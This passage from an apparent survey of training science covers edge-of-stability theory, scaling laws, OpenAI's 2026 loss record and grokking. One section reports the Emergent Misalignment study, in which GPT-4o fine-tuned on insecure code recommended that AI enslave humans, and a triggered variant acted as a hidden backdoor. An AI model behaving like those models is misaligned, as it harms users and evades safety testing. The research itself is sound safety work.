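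This agreement is unusually good for a theory of realistic networks, but the predictions got worse with high learning rates, with neurons whose response has a sharp corner, and with cross-entropy, the loss that developers use for language models. The tests also used all the data at every training step. Calculating the flow takes a lot of computation because the curvature and its gradient must be estimated repeatedly, so developers can't use it to predict how a large training run will end.

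The original derivation was informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the flow more carefully for losses shaped like a sharp valley. *Edge Flow* (2026) tracks the size of the swings separately and reproduces sharpness's initial overshoot of 2/η, which the central flow smooths out.

A more basic limitation is that the theory treats the loss as a black box. It describes how the learning rate limits sharpness, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain how this affects what the network learns. Central flows came eleven years after the exact solution for linear networks, and neither can be used to predict when a model will start to scheme, which UK AISI hopes a theory of training will eventually make possible.

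### Language models and newer optimizers

Several papers from 2026 examine whether these ideas apply to current training methods. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* adds momentum to the analysis and tests it on small image networks and a vision transformer. Momentum raises the stability threshold by a factor of (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ is the share of past movement that carries over. At the common setting of 0.9, the factor is 19. The threshold applies to the sharpness measured after Adam rescales each parameter, so the unscaled curvature can keep rising.

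*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) found that sharpness fell early and then rose through the rest of pretraining in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 787 million parameters. At each saved checkpoint, the researchers replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training at several learning rates. In one example, the simulation was stable at the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, so the real run was close to the edge of stability. Runs were commonly near the edge, but not when the learning rate became small enough, as it often does late in training, or when the batches were small.

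Muon fits the theory less well. It adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that every direction the update contains has equal strength. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon ran above the threshold that limits Adam and still trained stably. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a version without momentum in language models with 22 million to one billion parameters. In the simplest case of gradient descent, a step stops lowering the loss at the same curvature at which each step exactly reverses the last. With Muon, the two happen at different curvatures. Theorists may have to redo much of the analysis whenever developers change optimizers.

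### Dynamical and Bayesian accounts of stages

Singular learning theory also predicts that networks learn in stages, because a more complex solution has lower free energy than a simpler one once there is enough data. Both accounts predict that a linear network will learn strong patterns before weak ones, so the order alone can't show which account is right.

The dynamical account predicts when in training a stage will occur, given the starting weights and the learning rate, whereas the Bayesian account predicts which solution is preferred at a given amount of data, using a formula that contains no training steps. The predictions also scale differently with a pattern's strength, s. In the solved network, a pattern one third as strong takes somewhat less than three times as long to learn. In the Bayesian account, the loss from omitting a pattern is proportional to s², so the posterior needs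 at least nine times as much data before it includes the weaker pattern, if both patterns add the same amount to λ and the formula's constant is negligible.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares stages in SGD training with stages in the Bayesian posterior, using a toy model with six features in two dimensions. The model's solutions look like polygons. The pentagon has a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a λ of 8.5 but a lower loss. The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and sampling put the switch between 600 and 700, so the formula succeeded at a finite amount of data. However, the researchers never saw SGD make this switch, even with 1,000 examples.

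SGD did make other jumps, and most of them seemed to have a Bayesian counterpart. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed that when SGD jumps between two solutions, the posterior should make the same jump at some dataset size, but that SGD need not make every jump the posterior makes. For example, a region of high loss between two solutions can keep SGD from crossing.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) had the same problem. Its Bayesian theory matched networks trained with Adam only after the researchers discarded runs that got stuck in worse solutions. A Bayesian sampler with even slight noise eventually escapes such solutions, while training without noise can stay stuck forever. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) tries to reconcile the two accounts by arguing that late in training, SGD behaves like a posterior modified to reflect which regions SGD can reach. If this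 is right, the Bayesian account could describe where training tends to end up, but the dynamics would still determine the route and timing.

### An experiment that would separate them

One way to distinguish between the accounts is to change something that affects training but not the posterior, such as the optimizer. The posterior depends only on the data, the network, the loss and the prior, so a purely Bayesian account gives no reason for the stages to change with the optimizer.

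Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) did something close to this in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. In a linear network, a simplified version of Muon increases the weights for every pattern at the same constant rate. Since a is the product of two weights, a pattern reaches its target in a time proportional to √s. A pattern with s = 1 finishes at time 1 and one with s = 3 at time 1.7, whereas gradient descent on the same data learns the stronger pattern first.

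The optimizer also changed what the network learned. In one task, a network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, but saw only some of the pairings during training. With SGD, it learned a shared rule that also worked for the other pairings. With simplified Muon, it fit the training pairings equally well but memorized them separately. This matters for safety because UK AISI lists the question of which optimizers favor helpful over deceptive behavior as an open problem, and according to Dragutinović and colleagues, developers have already used Muon to train models such as DeepSeek-V4. The effect also depends on batch size, which, like the optimizer, doesn't appear in the posterior. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found that the noise from small batches makes Muon learn features one at a time again.

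These results are strong evidence against the idea that the posterior alone determines the stages, but they leave open whether the posterior is a good guide to ordinary SGD. A fairer test would use the polygon network, where the values of λ are known. Researchers could train it on between 300 and 1,200 distinct examples, repeating them so that every run has the same number of steps, and separately vary the starting weights and the learning rate. If the dynamical account is right, the times of the jumps should depend mainly on the starting weights and the learning rate. If the Bayesian account is right about which solution SGD tends to reach, long runs should end mostly at the pentagon below about 600 examples and mostly at the hexagon above 700, wherever they start. Both predictions could be correct. The runs would need enough noise to cross between the two solutions, since otherwise a failure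 to switch might only mean that SGD was stuck.

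## Empirical science of training: scaling laws and the faster gains of 2026

A scaling law can predict the final loss of a large training run with simple arithmetic, which no theory of training dynamics can yet do. Researchers train many small models, record how the final loss depends on model size, data and computing power, and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to a larger model that nobody has trained, without needing to know why the curve has that shape.

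A language model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate." Given the first three words, a model assigns some probability to "chocolate," and its loss on that word is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 if the probability is one half and 2.30 if it is one tenth. The model's overall loss is the average over a long text, also called its log-perplexity.

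### A formula and a prediction

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

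Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. DeepMind had already built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and wanted to know whether a smaller model would have been a better use of the same compute. The formula gives these predictions:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
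|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Limited data hurt Gopher far more than limited parameters did. The team trained Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The extrapolation was impressive because, in one of the team's three methods for estimating the best model size, the largest runs used less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute.

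The formula's own optimum for this budget is about 40 billion parameters rather than 70 billion, but the predicted loss there is only 0.006 lower, so a wide range of sizes would have done nearly as well. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates for the same budget range from 40 billion to 73 billion parameters, depending on the dataset and the fitting method.

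### How the 2022 law corrected the 2020 one

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law in 2020 which implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, or 3.2 in this case. With 100 times the compute, the model should be 30 times as large under the 2020 law but only 10 times as large under the 2022 finding. Developers had mostly followed the older advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had between 175 billion and 280 billion parameters, but their developers trained each on only about 300 billion tokens.

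Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference from the 2020 results to the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a training run, which improves the loss. The 2020 team planned every run for the same number of tokens and recorded losses partway through. Halfway through such a run, the learning rate is still high, so the model's loss is worse than if the run had been planned to end there. The 2020 experiments also used much smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters.

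*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) later reproduced the 2020 result and found other causes for its disagreement with the 2022 result. The earlier team had left the output layer out of its compute count, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of small runs, and not tuned the optimizer separately for each model size. Fixing these problems gave the 2022 result. Gradually lowering the learning rate was not essential, so Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation for their correction was partly wrong, although the correction itself was right. The paper also found that a fitted loss curve extrapolated well when the optimizer was tuned but poorly in its other experiments.

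*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found problems with the 2022 fit. It reconstructed part of the original data and refitted the formula, which raised E from 1.69 to 1.82. The two versions give similar losses for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97, but further scaling could remove another 0.25 of that loss in the original version and only 0.16 in the new one.

Both laws are now mainly of historical interest as advice, because they minimize the cost of training and ignore the cost of running the model afterward, which is lower for a small model. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers now train leading models on up to 100 times as much data as the 2022 ratio implies.

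### What a fitted law holds fixed

The five constants in the formula describe one way of training. N and D can vary, but the constants can change if the training text, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the network's design, the optimizer or the test text changes.

A modest change in a constant can reduce loss as much as a large increase in data. If a new method halved B, Chinchilla's loss from limited data would fall from 0.163 to 0.082. Getting the same reduction with the old method would take about 12 times as much data, because 12^0.28 is about 2. Someone still using the old curve would badly underestimate the next model's performance, even though the curve had been accurate for every earlier model.

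To measure how much the public recipes had improved, Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At their largest compute budget, better data gave the same performance with a twelfth of the compute, and better model designs reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7. They compared the models on benchmark questions because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. They also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

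Researchers also can't always tell from small experiments how a new method will change the curve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only 10% of the compute in a small run but is four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times as large. A developer who tested it only at the small scale might drop it.

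Part of a scaling law sometimes still holds when the method changes. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to models that generate text by filling in gaps over several passes instead of writing one token at a time. It took experiments to show that the exponents were similar to Hoffmann and colleagues' but that the best models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data for a given amount of compute.

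### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

AI companies rarely publish their losses, because the figures help competitors. OpenAI made an exception on November 22, 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress and as a basis for safety standards. The record covers the pretraining of 13 models, meaning the stage in which they learn to predict text, before any training as assistants. OpenAI measured all the losses on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. (These numbers are lower than Chinchilla's partly because code is more predictable than ordinary text.)

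Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. The factor depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten.

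If compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall more slowly each year under a scaling law with fixed constants. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, using ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.07, and another tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.05. For the loss to fall faster, compute must grow faster, the training method must improve, or both.

Some of the acceleration probably reflects how slow progress had been before. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A commenter on *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. The commenter doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks METR should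 have treated this as the default explanation.

Anthropic's figures support this view. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to METR's interpretation, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The factor of seven is therefore a poor estimate of how much the whole field has sped up, although some acceleration seems likely.

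Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help explain the faster gains of 2026. If the 2026 models lie on the curve through the earlier ones, extra compute is enough to account for the gains. If they lie well below it, OpenAI has found better methods, and the old scaling-law constants no longer apply.

There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as possible but unlikely. It also notes that the tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which would have hidden some progress during the flat years and made the later fall look more abrupt.

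### Loss and ability

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out much of what people want to know. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Conversely, Techkoll reports that when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, two broad indexes of capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, showed no break in their trends. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that this ability has developed separately from loss.

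The loss is also a poor predictor of which abilities will appear. Pachocki reported afterward that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had produced major results in mathematics. But as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

This matters for Pachocki's safety proposal, in which companies would agree on limits for loss and other measurements and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures and agrees that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But Lorica notes two of Anthropic's concerns about such a limit. Companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on one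 measured quantity is useful only to the extent that the quantity tracks danger, and reinforcement learning has already weakened that link.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can also measure dangerous behavior directly. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which describes the effects of fine-tuning GPT-4o (giving it a small amount of extra training) on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant's reply contained a security flaw that it didn't mention. Nothing in the data concerned ethics, politics or AI.

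The team then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. In some, it recommended that AI enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The team had picked those eight questions partly for their interesting results, so it also tested a larger set chosen in advance, where the rate was about 6%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how widespread the behavior was.

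Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough, and the apparent purpose of the reply mattered. Another model was fine-tuned on data in which the insecure code appeared only when the request contained a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent, so ordinary safety tests would have missed the problem.

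Betley and colleagues came across the effect while studying something else, and researchers they surveyed before publication found the results highly surprising. No theory of training had predicted them. The experiment was still immediately useful. It showed that a company that lets customers fine-tune its models should test far more than the task in the training data, and that harmless-looking changes to the context of an example can determine what a model learns from it.

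About four months later, mechanistic interpretability explained part of this problem, which had been discovered in a behavioral experiment. Researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after this kind of fine-tuning, and found a feature associated with morally questionable characters in the training text. Strengthening the feature made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the misalignment.

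The effect varied greatly between models, however. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company, showed almost none of it after the same training. Someone who tested only that model would have concluded that the training was safe.

### How far to trust a measurement

The empirical program produces results quickly. The correction to the 2020 scaling law took two years, and a small team outside the major companies discovered emergent misalignment with a few thousand examples and access to a commercial fine-tuning service. Empirical researchers have found other effects that theorists then tried to explain, such as networks that begin to generalize long after they have memorized their training data. These findings are all about actual finite networks, so they don't depend on whether the width or the number of examples is close enough to infinity.

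But a fitted curve, unlike a theorem, doesn't come with a list of assumptions that anyone can check against a new system. Researchers found out that optimizer settings could change the 2020 law only when they tried different settings, and nobody knows which features of today's training methods the current curves depend on. As Chinchilla's success illustrates, we have good reason to trust a curve for a somewhat larger model trained in the same way. We have much less reason to trust it after a company adopts a new optimizer or a new kind of reinforcement learning, and such changes are also the most likely to introduce new safety problems.

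The obvious remedy is to repeat the measurements whenever the method changes. This takes fairly little compute for small models, but measuring only small models would miss effects that appear only in large ones. An old curve is still useful, because a model that falls far from it has probably changed in a way worth investigating.

Companies will pay to measure loss curves anyway, so a charitable funder would probably add more by paying for experiments like the one by Betley and colleagues. Such experiments are cheap, and a company may have no commercial reason to run them on its own product.

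## One small network, several explanations: late generalization in modular addition

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that a network can memorize its training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then learn the general rule. They called this grokking. The discovery came from the empirical science of training, and researchers from the other four programs have since tried to explain it. Most of them worked on the same small problem, so their explanations are unusually easy to compare.

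The problem is addition modulo a prime number p, which works like addition on a clock with p hours. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 20 is 7. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn from examples that the symbols form a circle. With p = 113, there are 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add. Researchers train the network on some of these pairs, over and over, and test it on the rest.

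Power and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters on several operations modulo 97. Their best-known run was on division, with half of the possible equations in the training set. (For a network given only symbols, division modulo 97 is essentially the same problem as subtraction modulo 96.) The network got almost all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. It hardly improved on the other equations until about 100,000 steps, and it needed nearly a million to get them right.

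The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In a related task, when the training set held 25–30% of the equations, removing one percentage point of the data made the network take 40–50% longer to generalize. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply that time by five to eight. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared.

### Adding by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network does the addition. Their transformer had one layer, with attention heads followed by 512 neurons, and was trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. It generalized after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

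The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by combining rotations. It does this at five speeds, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn. The number 100 then sits at 140.2° and the number 20 at 172.0°. The network has the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them with a school identity:

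cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 100 + 20, the cosine of the summed angles is (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139), or about 0.67. The matching identity for the sine gives about −0.74. These are the cosine and sine of 312.2°, the angle for the number 7.

The last step gives every possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer, 7, scores 1, and its neighbor 8 scores 0.71. But 15 scores 0.998, because eight steps at this frequency come to 112/113 of a turn. With this frequency alone, 7 would barely outscore 15. The other four frequencies widen the gap. If all five count equally, 7 scores 5 in total and 15 scores 1.4.

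This is one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, and Nanda and colleagues tested it by intervening on the network. Removing any key frequency from the output seriously worsened its performance, while removing everything except the key frequencies cut its loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions that the output layer reads (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

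Even so, researchers disagree about how to describe what such networks do. Some had concluded that different networks learn different algorithms for modular addition, because their individual neurons differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that they all carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. An accurate circuit diagram can therefore still leave open which of its features are essential.

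### Progress that test accuracy hides

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five key frequencies, they could use saved copies of the network to check when the circuit had formed, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the training loss when the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend more on the circuit and less on memory.

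| Epochs | Phase | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | Training loss fell, and the key frequencies played no part |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly dropped |

So the sudden jump in test scores came at the end of a gradual process. Most of the circuit had already formed by then. Scores rose when weight decay removed the remaining memorization, which had been causing wrong answers to new sums.

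These measures are seriously limited as a warning system because computing them requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the fully trained network. They also could not predict when the jump would come, and they acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that the measures apply only to this kind of task.

A related account did lead to predictions that experiments confirmed. Barez and colleagues describe 2023 work by Vikrant Varma and others, who treated grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Weight decay favors whichever circuit gets the same result with smaller weights. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, but the generalizing circuit does not, so there should be a critical amount of data at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted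 that a network that had already generalized would go back to memorizing if trained further on too little data ("ungrokking"), and that near the critical amount a network might generalize late and only partly ("semi-grokking").

### From fixed features to learned ones

The circuit explains what the network learns but not why it memorizes first. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed that the network first fits the training data using its random initial features (the lazy regime) and only later learns features that suit the task. They expected grokking when the initial features suit the task badly, feature learning starts late, and there is enough data to find the rule but not so much that the network finds it immediately.

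Kumar and colleagues' main theoretical example was a different problem, learning a quadratic function of D inputs. A model with fixed features needs roughly D² examples, whereas a network that learns features can learn the function from roughly D. They therefore expected grokking at dataset sizes between D and D², and found it there.

Kumar and colleagues could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. A large α keeps the network lazy for longer, as large starting weights do, and a small α makes feature learning start early. They tried this on the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Raising α made the grokking more extreme, and at α = 0.15 the gap between training and test performance had almost vanished. This is strong evidence for the theory, because changing one number affected grokking as predicted in a network much more complicated than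 the one they had analyzed.

The result also undermines explanations that depend on weight decay. In the experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks never grokked without weight decay or some other pressure toward simplicity. But Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It still grokked, and its weights grew overall. Power and colleagues' most famous run had no weight decay either. Weight decay can clearly speed up grokking, but it can't be the general cause. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), the causal role of weight size is still unclear.

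The theory of Kumar and colleagues doesn't predict the exact amount of data required or the time until the jump, and it gives no reason to expect the network to use sines and cosines.

### What fixed features can't do

A network that stayed lazy throughout training would keep the same neural tangent kernel, making it the fixed-feature model of infinite-width theory. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can memorize modular addition but can't learn it efficiently.

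The proof relies on symmetry. Before training, the network treats all p symbols alike, so a fixed-feature model will on average do as well on the real addition table as on any table made by renaming the symbols. To do well on one, it would have to do well on all of them. But after training on n examples, its output is a combination of only n fixed functions, too few to approximate every renamed table. Unless the model is trained on at least some constant fraction of all the sums, its average squared error is at least half that of always answering zero.

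Networks with learned features need a smaller share of the data as p grows. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that about p^(5/3) of the p² sums are enough for a two-layer network to generalize, if it fits its training data with suitably small weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the fraction that is enough halves when p is eight times as large. For a fixed-feature model, the required fraction never falls below a constant, however large p is.

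The theorem doesn't give a useful value for that constant, so it can't establish that the 30% in Nanda and colleagues' experiment was too little for a fixed-feature model. A large squared error also doesn't always mean wrong answers, since the correct answer might still get the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave that question open, but their experiments provide some of the missing evidence. In a real network, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights could remove the delay entirely, though they made training slower.

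Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, showed that the limitation comes from using fixed features, not from the kernel method itself. Their experiment used no neural network or gradient descent. They fitted a kernel model exactly to the training sums modulo 61, measured which combinations of inputs most affected its output, gave those combinations more weight, and repeated the process. The model's accuracy on new sums was no better than chance for about eight rounds, then rose quickly to 100%. Its training loss was zero in every round, so nobody could have used it to predict the jump.

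They then gave an ordinary kernel model suitable features in advance. These came from a random table in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place, so the table encodes a circular structure but no sums. With these features, the fixed model generalized. A neural network given the same kind of features and trained on 17.5% of the sums reached perfect accuracy within several hundred epochs, whereas an ordinary network hadn't done so after 3,000.

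So learning the right features is the hard part of modular addition, but late generalization can have other causes. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking even in linear regression, and suggests that it may occur in any model whose search for a solution depends on both error and complexity.

### Which solution has the lower LLC

When two solutions fit the training data equally well, the posterior favors the one with the lower LLC. The obvious SLT hypothesis is therefore that the rotation circuit has a lower LLC than a memorized table.

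Panickssery and Vaintrob tested this at a two-day hackathon (*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, 2023), using networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons. For networks that had learned addition, the estimated LLC was close to 8p. The theory had predicted that it would grow in proportion to p, but with a minimum of 4p for a single circuit. They also trained networks on random tables, which a network can only memorize. For p up to 25, the estimate was close to the number of memorized examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, these formulas give 200 for addition and 500 for memorization, and the gap widens as p grows.

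This suggests how the preferred solution could change with the amount of data. If memorizing adds about 1 to the LLC per example, it is simpler than the circuit only when there are fewer than about 8p examples. For p = 53, the change would come at about 424 of the 2,809 possible sums. This estimate is rough because Watanabe's formula assumes that a solution's λ stays fixed as the data grow. The threshold resembles the critical dataset size in Varma and colleagues' account, with the LLC in place of the size of the weights.

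But in a grokking experiment the dataset doesn't change. If the posterior favors the circuit, it does so from the first step of training to the last, so this can't explain why the network takes so long to generalize. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the most thorough work on the question from 2026, accepts this, using the LLC to rank the two solutions and leaving the timing of the move between them to training dynamics.

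Its main experiment averaged 100 training runs with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons. The estimated LLC peaked after memorization and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved, even though the estimates used only training data. This fits the hypothesis. But the average curvature of the loss, a more traditional measure, rose and fell in nearly the same way during the transition. The two measures diverged only after the network had generalized, when the LLC kept falling and the curvature began to rise.

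The paper's formulas don't support the hypothesis as clearly. For this network, they put the LLC of the memorized solution between about 2,800 and 27,100, and that of a typical generalizing solution at about 80,900, which is the opposite of the order the hypothesis predicts. The generalizing solution can have the lower value only if most neurons stop contributing. No more than 343 of the 1,024 could remain effective for its LLC to fall below even the upper figure for memorization. The paper allows for this and calls its formula a generic reference value. Most neurons may well stop contributing in a real network, but then the explanation depends on the number of effective neurons, which the formula doesn't provide.

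The two studies also disagree about how width affects the final LLC. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* found that the LLC grew in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas Panickssery and Vaintrob found that it grew only slightly. The networks had different designs, so both results may be right, but it is unclear which would hold for other models. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) counts active components instead of estimating λ, but acknowledges that the count may be a loose substitute.

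### Can free energy predict the delay?

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to use SLT to explain the timing of generalization. The Arrhenius law in chemistry relates the speed of a reaction to the energy barrier that molecules have to cross. By analogy, Lakkapragada proposed that the time from memorizing to generalizing depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two solutions.

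For the test, Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add modulo 53, using 40% of the sums, which took over seven days of continuous computing on ordinary processors. Only 168 of the networks grokked. Among those, the delay was weakly related to the change in free energy, with a downward slope. Lakkapragada counts this slope as support for the hypothesis, but the paper's signs are inconsistent, and the formula as written predicts an upward slope. A second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, gave an upward slope, which turned downward when Lakkapragada changed the method for detecting transitions. Lakkapragada calls that test inconclusive.

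The analogy also has a problem, because the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them. A ball in a high valley may stay there for a long time if the ridge is tall, however deep the next valley is. Lakkapragada didn't measure barriers and lists a method for doing so as future work, so these experiments neither confirm nor refute a barrier theory of grokking.

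The paper's other tests had mixed results. For two-layer linear networks, LLC estimates followed the theoretical curve fairly well. For polynomials, the LLC should be about half the degree, but the estimates were too low. Lakkapragada suggests this is because the inputs were restricted to a short interval, which makes different polynomials nearly indistinguishable. In an experiment reported only in a footnote, a wide network that memorized had a lower LLC than a compact model that generalized. This doesn't contradict Watanabe's theorems, because the two models had different designs, but it means a low LLC is not a reliable sign of generalization when comparing different kinds of model.

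### Do the explanations compete?

| Account | Predicted beforehand | Explained only afterward | Leaves out | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation circuit | Which deletions would harm the network; in Varma and colleagues' version, ungrokking | The gradual progress behind the jump | When the jump comes | Long expert study of one network |
| Fixed to learned features | That rescaling the output would lengthen or remove the delay | Why large starting weights go with grokking | What algorithm the network learns | Theory for a simpler task, then varying one setting |
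| Fixed-feature limit | How the required data grow with p | Why so many kinds of network memorize first | Everything after the features change | Proofs specific to this task |
| SLT | How the LLC grows with p | The fall in the LLC during the jump | When SGD moves, and to which algorithm | Two days for the first estimates, plus tuning of the sampler |

These accounts mostly answer different questions and are compatible. The network first fits the data with random features, which can't capture addition. It then slowly builds a rotation circuit, which probably has a lower LLC than the memorized table.

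The explanations do compete over what causes the delay, and the dynamical account has better support on that question. Mohamadi and colleagues removed the delay by shrinking the network's starting weights, which the posterior doesn't depend on. On this problem, SLT has mainly added a measurement that tracks the transition without requiring knowledge of the circuit. That would be valuable on a network nobody had reverse-engineered, but it is less informative than it sounds. A reader of Panickssery and Vaintrob's post objected that the curve didn't show where generalization began, and that its rise might simply reflect the falling training loss.

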